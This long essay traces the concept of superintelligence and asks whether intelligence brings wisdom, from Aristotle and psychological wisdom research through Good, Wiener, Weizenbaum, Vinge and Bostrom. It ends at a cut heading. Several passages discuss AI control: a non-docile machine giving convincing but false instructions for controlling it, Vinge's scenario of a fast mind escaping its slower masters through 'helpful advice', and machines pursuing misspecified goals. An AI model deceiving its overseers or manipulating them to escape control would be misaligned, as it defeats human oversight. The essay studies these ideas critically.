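# What "superintelligence" means, and whether intelligence brings wisdom

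## Intelligence, wisdom and authority before computers

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. People now use the word mostly for machines that they expect to exist or say they are building. In March 2025 Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) listed "artificial superintelligence" as a type of artificial intelligence (AI) that is much more intelligent than any human and can think, act and learn independently. Since 29 September 2026 the executive branch of the United States has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for everything it previously called artificial intelligence. The concept raises the old question of whether a mind that is very good at solving problems also knows what is worth doing, and whether other people should do what it says.

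A hypothetical patient, a retired violinist of 78, has cancer. A hospital's computer system compares her treatment options and correctly finds that surgery followed by a certain course of chemotherapy gives her the best chance of being alive in five years. But the drug may leave her fingers permanently numb, and she thinks she would rather have two years in which she can play. The system ranked the options by survival because someone set it that task. Its calculation doesn't show that survival is the right criterion, so it doesn't settle whether she should want the treatment. A better system would take into account what she cares about, and might even predict which choice she would regret. That would help a good deal, but it wouldn't determine how much weight her regret deserves compared with her survival or what she owes her husband.

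It helps to distinguish capability, judgement and wisdom in this case. Capability is how well a system performs the tasks people set it, whatever those tasks are worth, and the hospital system is very capable. Judgement is deciding well in a particular case, which includes recognising what matters, what is uncertain and when to stop or ask. A doctor shows judgement if she notices that the survival figures come from much younger patients and that this patient keeps asking about her hands. Wisdom is lasting good judgement about ends as well as means, and awareness of the limits of one's knowledge.

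### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle drew much the same distinction in the fourth century BC. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general. He contrasts this with deliberating about what produces health or strength, which is closer to the narrower job the hospital system does.

Aristotle defines cleverness (*deinotes*) as the power to find the steps that lead to a target, whatever it is, and to hit it. If the target is noble, the cleverness deserves praise, and if the target is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness". He says that a bad man who is clever calculates correctly and gets exactly what he set out to get, but what he has got himself is a great evil.

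Practical wisdom needs cleverness, since good aims are of little use to someone who cannot find the means to achieve them. But Aristotle argues that a person can be clever without being practically wise. In his account, reasoning about action starts from a premise about which end is best. Cleverness helps a person achieve that end but does not supply the premise. Only a good person sees the right end, because wickedness distorts our view of what is best, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

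It is easy to accept that skill at finding means can serve good or bad ends, since some swindlers are efficient. Aristotle makes a much bigger claim when he says that only a good person sees the right end, because this assumes that there is a truth about ends and that good character is the way to it. A reader who doubts either assumption can still distinguish skill at finding means from the choice of ends. The distinction is also open to the objection that a strong enough reasoner might examine and correct its own starting points. Aristotle could reply that the reasoner would have to use the same faculty that wickedness has distorted. It is hard to say how far that reply applies to a mind quite unlike a human one.

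He also separates skill from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate errors with accidental ones. A potter who makes a lopsided bowl on purpose is better at the craft than one who makes it by accident, but someone who knowingly acts badly shows a greater lack of practical wisdom than someone who does so by mistake.

Aristotle did not think that learning gives people practical wisdom. Anaxagoras and Thales knew remarkable and difficult things, but people denied that they had practical wisdom when they saw how little the two understood their own advantage. Young people can become good mathematicians, but practical wisdom takes experience of particular cases, which they have not had time to gain. For example, someone who knows that chicken is wholesome will do more for health than someone who knows that light meats are digestible but not which meats are light. Good intentions without reason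 are not enough either, and Aristotle compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly.

### Two psychological accounts of wisdom

Psychologists took up wisdom in some numbers only in the 1980s, and a group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin built a test for it. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, treat wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", by which they mean knowledge and judgement about how to plan, manage and understand a good life. Their Berlin model has five criteria:

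- rich factual knowledge about life, for instance about human nature, relationships and social norms;
- rich procedural knowledge, such as how to give advice, weigh goals and keep a fallback plan;
- lifespan contextualism, which means seeing a problem within a whole life, past and future, and within its family, work and culture;
- relativism of values and life priorities, which means tolerating that people rank things differently, without treating all values as equal;
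- recognition and management of uncertainty, since human thinking has limits and nobody can fully know the future.

Any expert, a chess player included, needs the two kinds of knowledge. Baltes and Staudinger consider the other three criteria specific to wisdom.

In the test, a participant thinks aloud about a stranger's problem, such as what one should consider and do when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained judges score the transcript on a seven-point scale for each of five criteria, and the researchers call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five, for instance above 5. In *Wisdom-related knowledge*, a Berlin study of 60 adults, the raters judged only 5% of responses wise, and these were spread equally over three age groups between 25 and 81.

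Because psychologists wrote the test, it might favor psychologists. Clinical psychologists did score higher than comparable people from other professions, though they averaged only 3.8. So the group also tested 21 public figures, none of them psychologists, whom a panel of non-psychologists had nominated as wise. They did at least as well as the clinical psychologists.

The most useful result on the link between wisdom and intelligence comes from a study that compared wisdom scores with 33 measures of intelligence, personality and things in between, such as creativity and thinking style. Ten of the measures mattered, and together they accounted for 40% of the variation in the scores. Intelligence accounted for 2% that no other kind of measure also explained, while creativity and thinking style accounted for 15%. The 2% understates the role of intelligence because it leaves out the overlap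 between intelligence and the other measures. The study also compared human adults with one another, so it can't show what happens far outside the human range, where a superintelligence would be.

Talking with others seems to help people give wiser answers. In another experiment, some participants discussed the problem with someone close to them and then had time to think before they answered. Their scores rose by nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. Imagined conversations with a person of their choice also helped. Baltes and Staudinger regard individuals as only "weak" carriers of wisdom.

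A participant's answer about a fictional girl may have little to do with how he runs his own life, and Baltes and Staudinger concede that they had almost no evidence connecting the two. They also considered requiring that a wise person use the knowledge for the good of others as well as her own, but thought the existing criteria already reflected motive to some degree. Still, judges who score transcripts cannot easily tell whether a participant cares about the girl or only knows what a wise answer sounds like.

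The American psychologist Robert Sternberg included motive in his definition of wisdom. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The balance theory of wisdom doing the right thing* (2015) reproduces the 1998 wording of his balance theory, which defines wisdom as the application of tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up through experience), as mediated by values, to achieve a common good. Sternberg's later version, in *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, adds intelligence, creativity and common sense, and specifies "positive ethical values". Both versions also require several kinds of balance.

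Her wish to play is an intrapersonal interest, concerning only herself. The interests of her husband, who would nurse her, are interpersonal, and those of the hospital, which has other patients waiting, are extrapersonal. Sternberg says a wise person must balance all these interests over the short and long term. The person must also balance adapting to a situation, shaping it, and choosing a different one. The violinist could accept the standard treatment, press for a milder drug, or leave the ward and go home.

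The weights can differ, depending on how far each option serves a common good, and Sternberg admits that people have no agreed definition of that. He considers finding a truly common good, and persuading others of it, a large part of wisdom. But his account leaves the hardest step undone, because a programmer who gave a computer all of Sternberg's headings would still have to decide what good the balancing should serve.

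Sternberg's view is close to Aristotle's view of cleverness, in that he says people can use practical intelligence for bad or selfish ends. He also thinks, though he gives no figures, that citizens and leaders who fail in their duties are more likely to lack wisdom than analytical intelligence, and that their typical faults include falsely believing that they are omniscient or invulnerable. *Wisdom*, his later book with the Austrian psychologist Judith Glück, describes wise people as smart people who use their strengths for a common good.

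Whether intelligence brings wisdom depends on which of these accounts of wisdom one uses. Aristotle and Sternberg define wisdom as requiring good aims, so for them the question becomes whether intelligence brings good aims. The Berlin model gives more weight to knowledge, so a machine that has learned from a great deal of human writing has a better chance of meeting its standard.

### Knowing and commanding

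Suppose the hospital system did have wisdom. Would the violinist have to do as it says?

Suppose a weather forecaster with a good record announces a gale by noon. A skipper has good reason to believe her, which makes her an epistemic authority, a source whose statements give others good reason to believe them. She cannot keep him in port, but the harbour master can. If the harbour master closes the harbour, the skipper has a duty to stay, even if he expects the gale to miss. This makes the harbour master a practical authority, a person or body whose directives give others a duty or good reason to act as told.

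The harbour master may well know less about weather than the forecaster, but his office and the law behind it give him the power to close the harbour. If the forecaster doubles her accuracy, skippers should believe her more readily, but she still can't close the harbour. Her skill might be a reason to make her harbour master, but someone would have to appoint her. Her forecast also doesn't settle whether a trip is worth the risk. A lifeboat crew and a mackerel fisherman can believe the same forecast and rightly make different decisions.

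Expert advice can have nearly the force of a command when nobody disputes the aim. A skipper who wants only to get home alive has every reason to follow the forecaster's advice, but he set that aim himself. The violinist has not yet settled on hers, and where the law lets an adult refuse treatment, the ward must accept her refusal however good the system's figures are.

Aristotle touches on both kinds of authority without explicitly separating them. He gives a reason to listen to old and experienced people when he writes that we ought to attend to their unproved opinions no less than to demonstrations, because experience has taught them to see correctly. He also writes that practical wisdom "issues commands", while understanding, which concerns the same matters, "only judges". These commands are conclusions about what ought to be done, and he doesn't say in this passage that the people who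 reach them should hold office.

Aristotle then raises a difficulty that anticipates the case for letting a wiser machine decide. If it is enough to obey others who have practical wisdom, we may not need to acquire it ourselves, just as people who want to be healthy go to a doctor instead of studying medicine. Part of his reply is that someone who does what the laws prescribe, but unwillingly or in ignorance, is not yet a just person, because a good person chooses such acts for their own sake. Deference, which means adopting another's belief or decision in place of one's own, can therefore lead someone to do the right thing without choosing it for its own sake.

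This reply has little force for the technical side of the violinist's decision. She does not want to become good at choosing drugs, and she loses nothing by letting an expert choose the dose. The reply has more force when she is deciding what her remaining years are for.

### The word before the machines

The word "superintelligence" once named a mind that had both wisdom and a right to rule. *Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024) traces the word through the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) and a newspaper database. The OED's first quotation, from 1822, is about God and applies the word "providence" to "the Divine Superintelligence". A superintelligence at that time was a being, usually a spiritual one. From 1839 the word could also mean a capacity for spiritual or paranormal insight into what lies beyond normal human understanding. The secular sense, great intellectual power that ordinary people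 could have, became established around 1876.

People described as superintelligent could still be seen as lacking other qualities. A writer in 1916 spoke of the Germans' "super-intelligence" and denied in the same sentence that they were an imperial race. A quotation from 2007 describes film nerds whose superintelligence makes up for their social and physical limitations. Newspapers were late to apply the word to machines. The earliest use that Nerlich found in English-language papers is from 1977, in an article on a science fiction novel by Algis Budrys about a newsman and his self-aware computer. By 1981 a newspaper was announcing a debate on "creating superintelligence".

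The date of 1822 is provisional, because someone may yet find an older example. Examining the OED's *Seward and first quotations* (2010) explains that the dictionary's editors look for the earliest printed example of each usage. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* also gives about 1822, but for a broader sense, an entity that surpasses humans in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of it.

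The meaning of "intelligence" was changing too. By the nineteenth century, people increasingly used the word for high mental ability, and it was losing its links with virtue, character and the divine, according to Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science*. In Unseen Histories' *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan*, the historian dates the modern idea of intelligence as a single, measurable quality to the end of that century. The secular sense of "superintelligence" appeared in the same decades. The timing is consistent with a link, but nobody has shown that one change caused the other.

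Believers ascribed knowledge, good ends and the right to rule to God, whether they called him a "superintelligence" or something else. Catholic Answers' *Divine Providence* describes providence as God in his wisdom ordering all events towards the purpose of creation, with human beings serving him in obedience. When writers began to apply "superintelligence" to clever people, they did not imply that those people were good or had a right to rule, as the line about the Germans shows.

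Nerlich suspects that the old sense is returning. She quotes a 2024 news item's promise of an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being" and warns that superintelligence may be something people believe in more than something they could recognise. Her warning is fair about the tone of some writing on AI, but one news item is weak evidence for how most people understand the word.

The word's origin also does not determine what it implies now. "Nice" once meant foolish but is now a compliment. *Intelligence* (2024) traces how the meaning of "intelligence" has shifted over six centuries, becoming more general while also gaining specialised senses in psychology, security and computing. The prefix does not settle the question either, because "super-" can mark a higher position (superstructure), a higher rank (superintendent) or a high degree (superfine). Both of Merriam-Webster's current senses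 concern intelligence alone, and Cambridge Dictionary adds only independence. The divine use of 1822 is therefore no reason to expect wisdom from a superintelligent machine or to obey it, though the loss of that use does not prove that such a machine would be unwise. Finding out whether people still hear rank or holiness in the word would require testing them.

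## The first machine definitions and the first warnings about judgement, 1960–1976

Press accounts often credit John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, with coining the word "superintelligence". Business Today, for example, states that he first used it in the early 1950s, for the possibility of machines surpassing human intellect. The word was in print in 1822, so he can't have coined it. Writers who link von Neumann to the idea usually rely on a tribute to him that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage is about technology in general and doesn't mention superintelligence or thinking machines. Von Neumann may have used the word on some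 other occasion, but Ulam's recollection isn't evidence that he did.

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning from the British mathematician Alan Turing that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Turing added that people ought to "feel greatly humbled" even if they could keep such machines in check, for example by cutting the power at critical moments. He did not define the kind of machine he was warning about, but Irving John Good, who had been the chief statistician in his wartime code-breaking team, later did.

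### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

The definition sets a very high bar. A machine that plays perfect chess doesn't meet it, and neither does one that equals the best human in every field. Good doesn't mention wisdom, and whether his definition includes it depends on what counts as an intellectual activity. Deciding how to spend one's last years certainly takes thought. If that counts, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition deliberate about it better than anyone, and on Aristotle's account it would then have to be good. Good's argument does not depend on any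 of this, because the only activity it uses is designing machines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
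5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, on one condition, which concerns control.

Most of the argument up to the third step follows from the definition. One small gap is that Good compares the machine with any one person, while a team would probably have spent years building it. To improve on its own design, the machine would have to outdo the whole team. It might do that by working faster, or by running as many copies of itself as the team has members.

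The explosion is harder to establish. If the first machine improves on human intelligence by one unit, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches two units. If each generation adds at least as much as the one before, the total gain has no limit. Which happens depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and that doesn't follow from Good's definition. Gizmodo calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof", but the passage doesn't justify the word "unquestionably".

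Even if the explosion happened, people would still have decisions to make. Machines could invent a new drug, for example, but someone would have to decide which diseases mattered most and who got the drug first.

Good's condition is that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", where "docile" means easy to teach or lead. Bookmate quotes the passage with the condition, but the quotation page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it, which makes the claim unconditional. If very high intelligence guaranteed docility, Good would have had no reason to add the condition, so he evidently did not take docility for granted.

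The condition leaves people with practical authority, since they still give the orders. But the machine becomes the epistemic authority, and people have to rely on it even to learn how to control it.

A docile machine would give correct instructions for controlling it, but a machine that was not docile could give false instructions that sounded just as good. People would need some other way to tell which kind they had. They might not need to match the machine's intellect to do so, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Checking helps less if the mistake shows up only once the machine is out of control. The successors that the machine designs would also have to be docile, but Good's condition mentions only the first machine.

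None of this led Good to recommend delay. Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

### Wiener and the bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and docile. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compares the problem with slavery. A slave owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and Wiener argues that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. The comparison is weak evidence about machines because a machine, unlike an enslaved person, might have only the aims that its designers gave it. Wiener's better-known warning is about a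 machine that does exactly what its designers told it to do.

He was replying to people who argued that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it, so people would always stay in charge. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple version gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces gained and their freedom to move, adds up the score for each possible move and plays the best one. The learning version also stops occasionally to review past games and find weights that would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors and the aim of winning, but could no longer follow many of the steps that led to the machine's moves.

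Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. A vast stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He presumably wanted profit, and making more bottles served that goal only as long as people were buying them. The factory works as programmed, and a more capable one would bankrupt him sooner.

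Wiener concludes that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger depends on how fast the machine works compared with how soon people notice a problem, so an owner who visits his warehouse every Friday can survive a badly chosen goal. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. Turing's idea of turning off the power has the same limitation, because the operator has to know when to do it.

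He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because gaining that experience would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

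A really intelligent factory might realise that its owner didn't want to go bankrupt, but it could know this and still be set to maximise bottles. A factory that noticed the full warehouse and stopped to ask would be showing some judgement, and its builders would have to make it act on what it noticed. The bottle factory obeys its owner perfectly, so docility of the kind Good wanted is not enough.

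### ELIZA

The next warning came from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who had watched people use a far simpler machine. According to The Guardian (2023), he created the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and gave it the role of a psychotherapist. Users typed messages on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the program typed back.

ELIZA searched each message for keywords. Each keyword had patterns, and each pattern had templates for a reply. One rule might turn "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" If a user typed "I am afraid of losing my music", the program would take everything after "I am", change "my" to "your", and print "HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN AFRAID OF LOSING YOUR MUSIC". That reply sounds attentive, but the same rule would answer "I am a teapot" with "HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN A TEAPOT".

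When a message contained no keyword, ELIZA replied with a stock phrase, such as a request to go on, or returned to something the user had typed earlier. It had no knowledge of the topics users raised. The role of therapist suited it because a therapist can keep answering with questions without seeming ignorant.

People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture outline, people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language.

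The people who confided in ELIZA may not have been fooled. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford University, wondered in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing that they were only talking to themselves. He compared this with reading a book, and he called the answers then available to this question "speculative and anecdotal". People tell a diary things they would not tell a friend, and they don't think the diary understands. The separate belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding was false.

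### Decisions that computers should not make

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* came out in 1976. Calculation here means following rules to get from given inputs to a result. Weizenbaum thought judgement also draws on a person's whole experience of human life. According to Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, Weizenbaum held that the proper question was whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could.

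Some critics nevertheless thought Weizenbaum was saying that computers would never reason as powerfully as people. He denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), quoting his own book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, and that its intelligence, however great, would always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

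His main example of a task to keep from computers was psychotherapy. He objected even if a program might cure people, because prefrontal lobotomy (an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain) also "cures" certain disorders while doing terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects. Many surgeons, he said, spend years seeing patients as things to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some distance from the patient while operating, but thought they should never lose sight of the whole person.

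Weizenbaum also made a broader criticism of what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a technical problem about means. Another University of St Andrews lecture outline, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises his story of some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough. They proposed the widespread use of landmines instead, which Aristotle would have called cleverness.

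Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, tried to put the book into a short argument. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, set it out roughly like this:

- It is wrong to make others treat people as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe.
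- It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that using something without full understanding always treats the person as less than whole. Buchanan notes that we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, for instance when they vote. He adds that, taken to the extreme, Weizenbaum's view would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program.

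Buchanan's version of the case against computers also depends on their inability to understand human problems fully, so it would no longer hold if a computer came to understand them. Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy is partly independent of what computers can do, because he worried about how being treated by a machine affects a patient's view of himself. That worry could remain even if the machine improved greatly. But it is a prediction, and he gave no evidence for it beyond the comparison with surgeons.

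### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was the most combative critic of Weizenbaum's book. In a draft review from March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. After Weizenbaum replied, McCarthy (1976) addressed his points one at a time in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*.

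McCarthy thought work on therapy programs was premature and did not support any existing one, but he asked whether it was immoral even to try to make one, given the usual tests for efficacy and side effects. He said that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it doesn't cure people. By the same reasoning, a program that left patients thinking of themselves as objects would have failed as a treatment, and a proper medical trial could detect this. This is a good answer to the fear that such programs would harm patients. But Weizenbaum also thought that machine therapy would damage a whole culture's idea of what a human being is, and a trial that compared treated and untreated patients would not measure that.

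McCarthy rejected the claim that different experience prevents a computer from understanding people. He pointed out that people who can't see, hear or speak develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. Their example shows that a mind can learn a great deal through very few channels, but they still have human bodies and needs, and other people usually bring them up, so they share far more with the rest of us than a computer does. Lederberg dismissed much of the book as assertion but found its claim about experience persuasive. He thought that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, and that we should demand the same of the people we trust for ethical leadership. He warned against both "lazy delegation to machines" and "superstitious deference to super-human abstractions".

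McCarthy also defended rationality. If the Defense Department, for example, put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers, he would blame the assumptions rather than logic. This fairly describes what went wrong in Wiener's bottle factory. But the assumptions may include the goal, as they did in the violinist's hospital, and somebody has to choose the goal. The scientists who proposed landmines may have made no error of logic. Weizenbaum complained that people who see only technical problems stop noticing that they have chosen a goal.

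The two men also argued about moral authority. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who and what they are don't need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this "menacing" because he expected would-be priests to appear and decide who qualified. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the opposite, that people don't need expert guidance on moral questions. After rereading the passage, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum was not setting himself up as a judge, but he still thought such vague sayings attract priests.

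Weizenbaum's principle would rule out any machine as a moral expert, however intelligent. The principle probably goes too far, because people often see a decision more clearly after talking it over, as the Berlin experiments on wisdom found. The violinist might learn a lot from a nurse who has seen many patients make the same choice, and the violinist would still be the one choosing.

Weizenbaum did offer some guidelines for which work to avoid. He rejected tools that attack life or replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and he wanted people to give up projects whose side effects are irreversible and hard to foresee. Buchanan called these guidelines incomplete, because almost any worthwhile research, on energy or transport for example, could have unforeseen effects or be turned against life. Weizenbaum did not ask others to adopt his criteria, but advised them to refuse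 to do anything their conscience tells them is wrong. Buchanan replied that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not necessarily make us safer.

Buchanan preferred a practical test, under which a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. The program should help by showing its reasoning and answering questions about its assumptions. This is sensible advice for a hospital that uses a program to compare treatments, but it is much harder to follow with Wiener's checkers program, whose programmer had already lost track of its reasoning. A manager of Good's ultraintelligent machine might still be able to override its decisions without knowing when to do so.

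## How wisdom entered the definition and left it, 1993–2014

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, quotes Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but complains that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge says such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

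Vinge presented the essay at a NASA symposium on 30–31 March 1993. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an earlier short piece on the subject, published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones, after which our ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought such minds could arise through computers, through large networks that "wake up" together with their users, through very close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

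He distinguished two degrees of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind works like a human mind but much faster. Strong superhumanity takes more than speed, which he illustrated with a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

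Even the weak kind worried Vinge. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years, he argued, they could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, who would have little time to check the advice. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would help, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

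Wisdom plays no part in Vinge's account of superhuman minds. He does mention ethics, and recalls Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He adds that most of his friends don't believe in it. He also imagines human-level machines with a one-sided "dedication" that would put a person in a mental hospital. He hopes that some superhuman minds will be kind, but he doesn't argue that their intelligence would make them so.

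### "General wisdom", 1997–2009

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, added wisdom to the definition. In version 1.1 of his paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, dated 10 December 1997, Bostrom (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He gives three examples of what this covers: social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom".

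Bostrom revised the paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, on 25 October 1998 and published it that year in a futures journal (Bostrom, 1998). He kept the three examples and added that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious. He also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A second journal reprinted the paper in 2006.

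People therefore have good reason to date the definition to either 1997 or 1998. An entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, dates it to 1997 and still quotes the wording with "general wisdom". The entry also uses "weak superintelligence" for a superintelligence that develops out of human beings, for instance through brain implants, which is not what Vinge meant by "weak".

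Bostrom doesn't define "general wisdom" where he uses the phrase, and his calculations don't depend on a definition. He estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second and works out when computers will be as fast, but a computer that fast could still lack wisdom. He does suggest that, with suitable hardware and programming, a machine could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults. People can gain some wisdom this way, though many children don't.

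If wisdom is part of the definition, every superintelligence is wise, but only in the way that every bachelor is unmarried. A machine that outdid all the world's scientists but had poor judgement about life would not disprove the claim, because it wouldn't count as a superintelligence. Anyone who wanted to use the word for a real machine would first have to test its wisdom, which the psychologists in Berlin found difficult even with people.

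By 2009 Bostrom had moved wisdom from his definition of superintelligence to his description of intelligence. In a short essay on superintelligence, written for the website Edge when it asked contributors what would change everything, he said that by "intelligence" he meant a range of capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. He defined superintelligence only as a general intelligence far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". Readers could infer that this included wisdom only from his description of intelligence a page earlier.

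### The definition of 2014

The definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) no longer mentions wisdom. He tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify, because it is only good at chess. He allows for superintelligence in a single domain, such as engineering, but says he will always note that restriction.

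In an endnote to the definition, Bostrom says it resembles ones he gave in 2003 and 2006, and compares it with Good's. He doesn't mention that he has dropped wisdom, so readers will notice only if they compare the texts.

Bostrom gives a reason for keeping wisdom and superintelligence apart some thirty pages later. He suggests thinking of wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", then imagines an organisation with a huge and very well coordinated staff. It can run almost any business and invent almost any technology. But it doesn't take proper precautions against catastrophes that could end humanity, so it collapses after a short period of explosive growth. Bostrom says this organisation could still be a superintelligence. He warns against rolling every desirable quality into "one giant amorphous concept", and concludes that there can be powerful intelligent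 systems that are "neither inherently good nor reliably wise".

This is a good argument against Bostrom's earlier definition, although he doesn't present it as one. Once the words have separate meanings, we can ask whether great intelligence tends to bring wisdom, and the answer might be no. The answer affects how to read the rest of the book, where he recommends a principle of epistemic deference to a superintelligence.

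As with Good's definition, it is unclear whether the new one covers wisdom, because deciding what matters could be one of the "domains of interest". But "virtually all" allows exceptions, and the imaginary organisation is evidently meant to be one.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, so it is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, sending a message around the world at the speed of light would feel about as slow as flying around it feels to us. Bostrom thinks such minds might move into the same building if they wanted to talk a lot.

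More time to think can improve a decision. If the violinist's doctor could think for a year between two of her patient's sentences, she would probably notice that the survival figures came from younger people. But the patient would still speak at the usual rate, so the doctor would learn no more about her from the conversation. If Aristotle was right that practical wisdom requires experience of particular cases, a fast mind might take as long as anyone else to acquire it.

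A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, is far better than that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in every 10 billion is a genius like Newton, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a system is best at problems that people can divide into parts and then solve and check separately. In 1998 Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community on principle. Under his 2014 account a group can qualify, although no present-day group comes close.

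A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the gap with the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees, but admits that the idea is unclear, because nobody has met a mind much better than the best human ones. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) quotes a doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio suggested that problems may get harder so steeply that more computing power and knowledge bring little further intelligence, which might be why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. He said that nobody knew enough to do more than make informed guesses, and he has since become much more worried about AI.

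Bostrom thinks that any one of the three forms could eventually build the others. All three are ways of thinking better, and *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of the chapter, treats "nice vs. nasty" as a separate way minds can differ. Wisdom may be harder to separate from quality than from speed or numbers. Bostrom speculates that progress on the old problems of philosophy has been slow because human brains are poorly suited to them, and he compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Some of those problems are about how to live, so if he is right, a quality superintelligence might understand ends better than we do, though it would not necessarily pursue them.

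### Legg and Hutter's formula

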